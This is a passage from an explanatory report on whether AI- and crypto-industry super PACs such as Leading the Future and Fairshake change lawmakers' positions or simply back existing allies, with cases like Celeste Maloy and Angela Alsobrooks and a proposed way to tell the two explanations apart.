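Leading the Future's incumbents are also hard to judge, because there are no comparable House votes on AI from before and after it endorsed them. Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Torres had all said that AI needs regulation before the network endorsed them in May. The House had voted a year earlier on a moratorium on state AI laws, but only as part of a budget bill that Democrats opposed on many other grounds. No AI bill that committees took up over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Democrats whom the network endorsed in September had even less time to show a change before the election. The network describes its aim as selecting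 candidates, and told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

The most suggestive case is Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Public First's Republican arm spent $1 million supporting her, and in December she became the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three proposals. The network may have won her over, or it may have helped a member who already shared its concerns. Either way, her support is especially useful to the network's donors because a bill with sponsors from both parties has a better chance of passing.

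### Whether the threat made lawmakers cautious

The claim that super PACs frighten lawmakers comes mostly from the super PACs' critics and targets. Public Citizen said in 2025 that crypto's election spending had "frightened many others into pro-crypto" positions. White wrote after the 2026 election that much of the groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that their losses had reduced that fear. Neither quotes a legislator who admits to dropping a bill or changing a vote. Few legislators would admit to either, so the lack of admissions is only weak evidence that the fear has no effect.

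Angela Alsobrooks's 2024 Senate campaign in Maryland comes closest to a documented case. Fairshake had helped defeat Katie Porter in California's Senate primary that year and signaled that it might intervene in Maryland too. Within days, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, Alsobrooks answered a questionnaire from Stand With Crypto. She said she had no experience trading crypto but agreed with each of the industry's talking points. She later cosponsored the GENIUS Act.

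The timing suggests that the threat worked before Fairshake had spent anything on the race. But Alsobrooks had shown no earlier interest in crypto, so she may have had no position to change. She also voted with the other Democrats to block the GENIUS Act in May 2025, so any influence the industry had over her was limited.

Several legislators proposed stronger AI rules after seeing what happened to Bores. Andrew Gounardes, his partner on New York's RAISE Act, introduced a stricter bill in October. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The December proposals went further than any before them.

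Most of the federal sponsors had little to fear in the short run. Hawley, Blumenthal and Schiff were not up for election in 2026. The House sponsors released their texts in December, a month after the election, when their next primaries were more than a year away. The draft Trahan released in June included the preemption that the industry wanted, but her December bill leaves stronger state laws alone. She may have felt freer after the election. She may also have needed preemption in June to keep the support of Obernolte, who is not formally on the new bill.

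Counting new bills also misses ideas that legislators drop while drafting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills on advanced AI had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over California's failed 2024 safety bill. The shift happened before the AI super PACs existed, so an industry can narrow what legislators propose without spending anything on elections.

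### What would tell the two explanations apart

If money buys lawmakers' votes, lawmakers should move toward a donor's position after the donor spends or threatens to spend, and similar lawmakers who face neither should not. If donors instead back candidates who already agree with them, those candidates' views should not change, and the donor gains only when the money changes who wins.

Helping elect new allies can matter as much as changing sitting lawmakers' minds. In Texas, for example, Fairshake could help Christian Menefee replace Al Green instead of having to change Green's mind about crypto. New allies can also shape a bill long before the final vote. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that several members whom Fairshake helped elect in 2024 joined the committees that drafted the stablecoin law.

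To separate the two, a researcher would need each member's position on preemption from before the AI networks first spent money, and then a vote on preemption itself. The researcher could then compare members who started with the same position, some of whom got help and some of whom didn't. The record of earlier positions would include statements on AI by Foushee, Maloy and the Democrats whom Leading the Future has endorsed.

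The effect of the threat is harder to measure, because every member of Congress can see what happened to Bores. One way is to compare senators, since only about a third of them face voters in any election. If senators who are up for reelection in 2028 vote more cautiously on AI than colleagues with similar views who are not up until 2032, fear of the super PACs is a plausible reason.

So far the evidence on AI fits selection better, because the Democrats whom the networks helped mostly already had suitable records. Crypto offers some evidence of persuasion or pressure, in Alsobrooks's questionnaire and perhaps in the 11-day reversal on GENIUS. But the crypto industry, with more money than before, couldn't get the Clarity Act past Senate Democrats once they had strong reasons of their own to oppose it.
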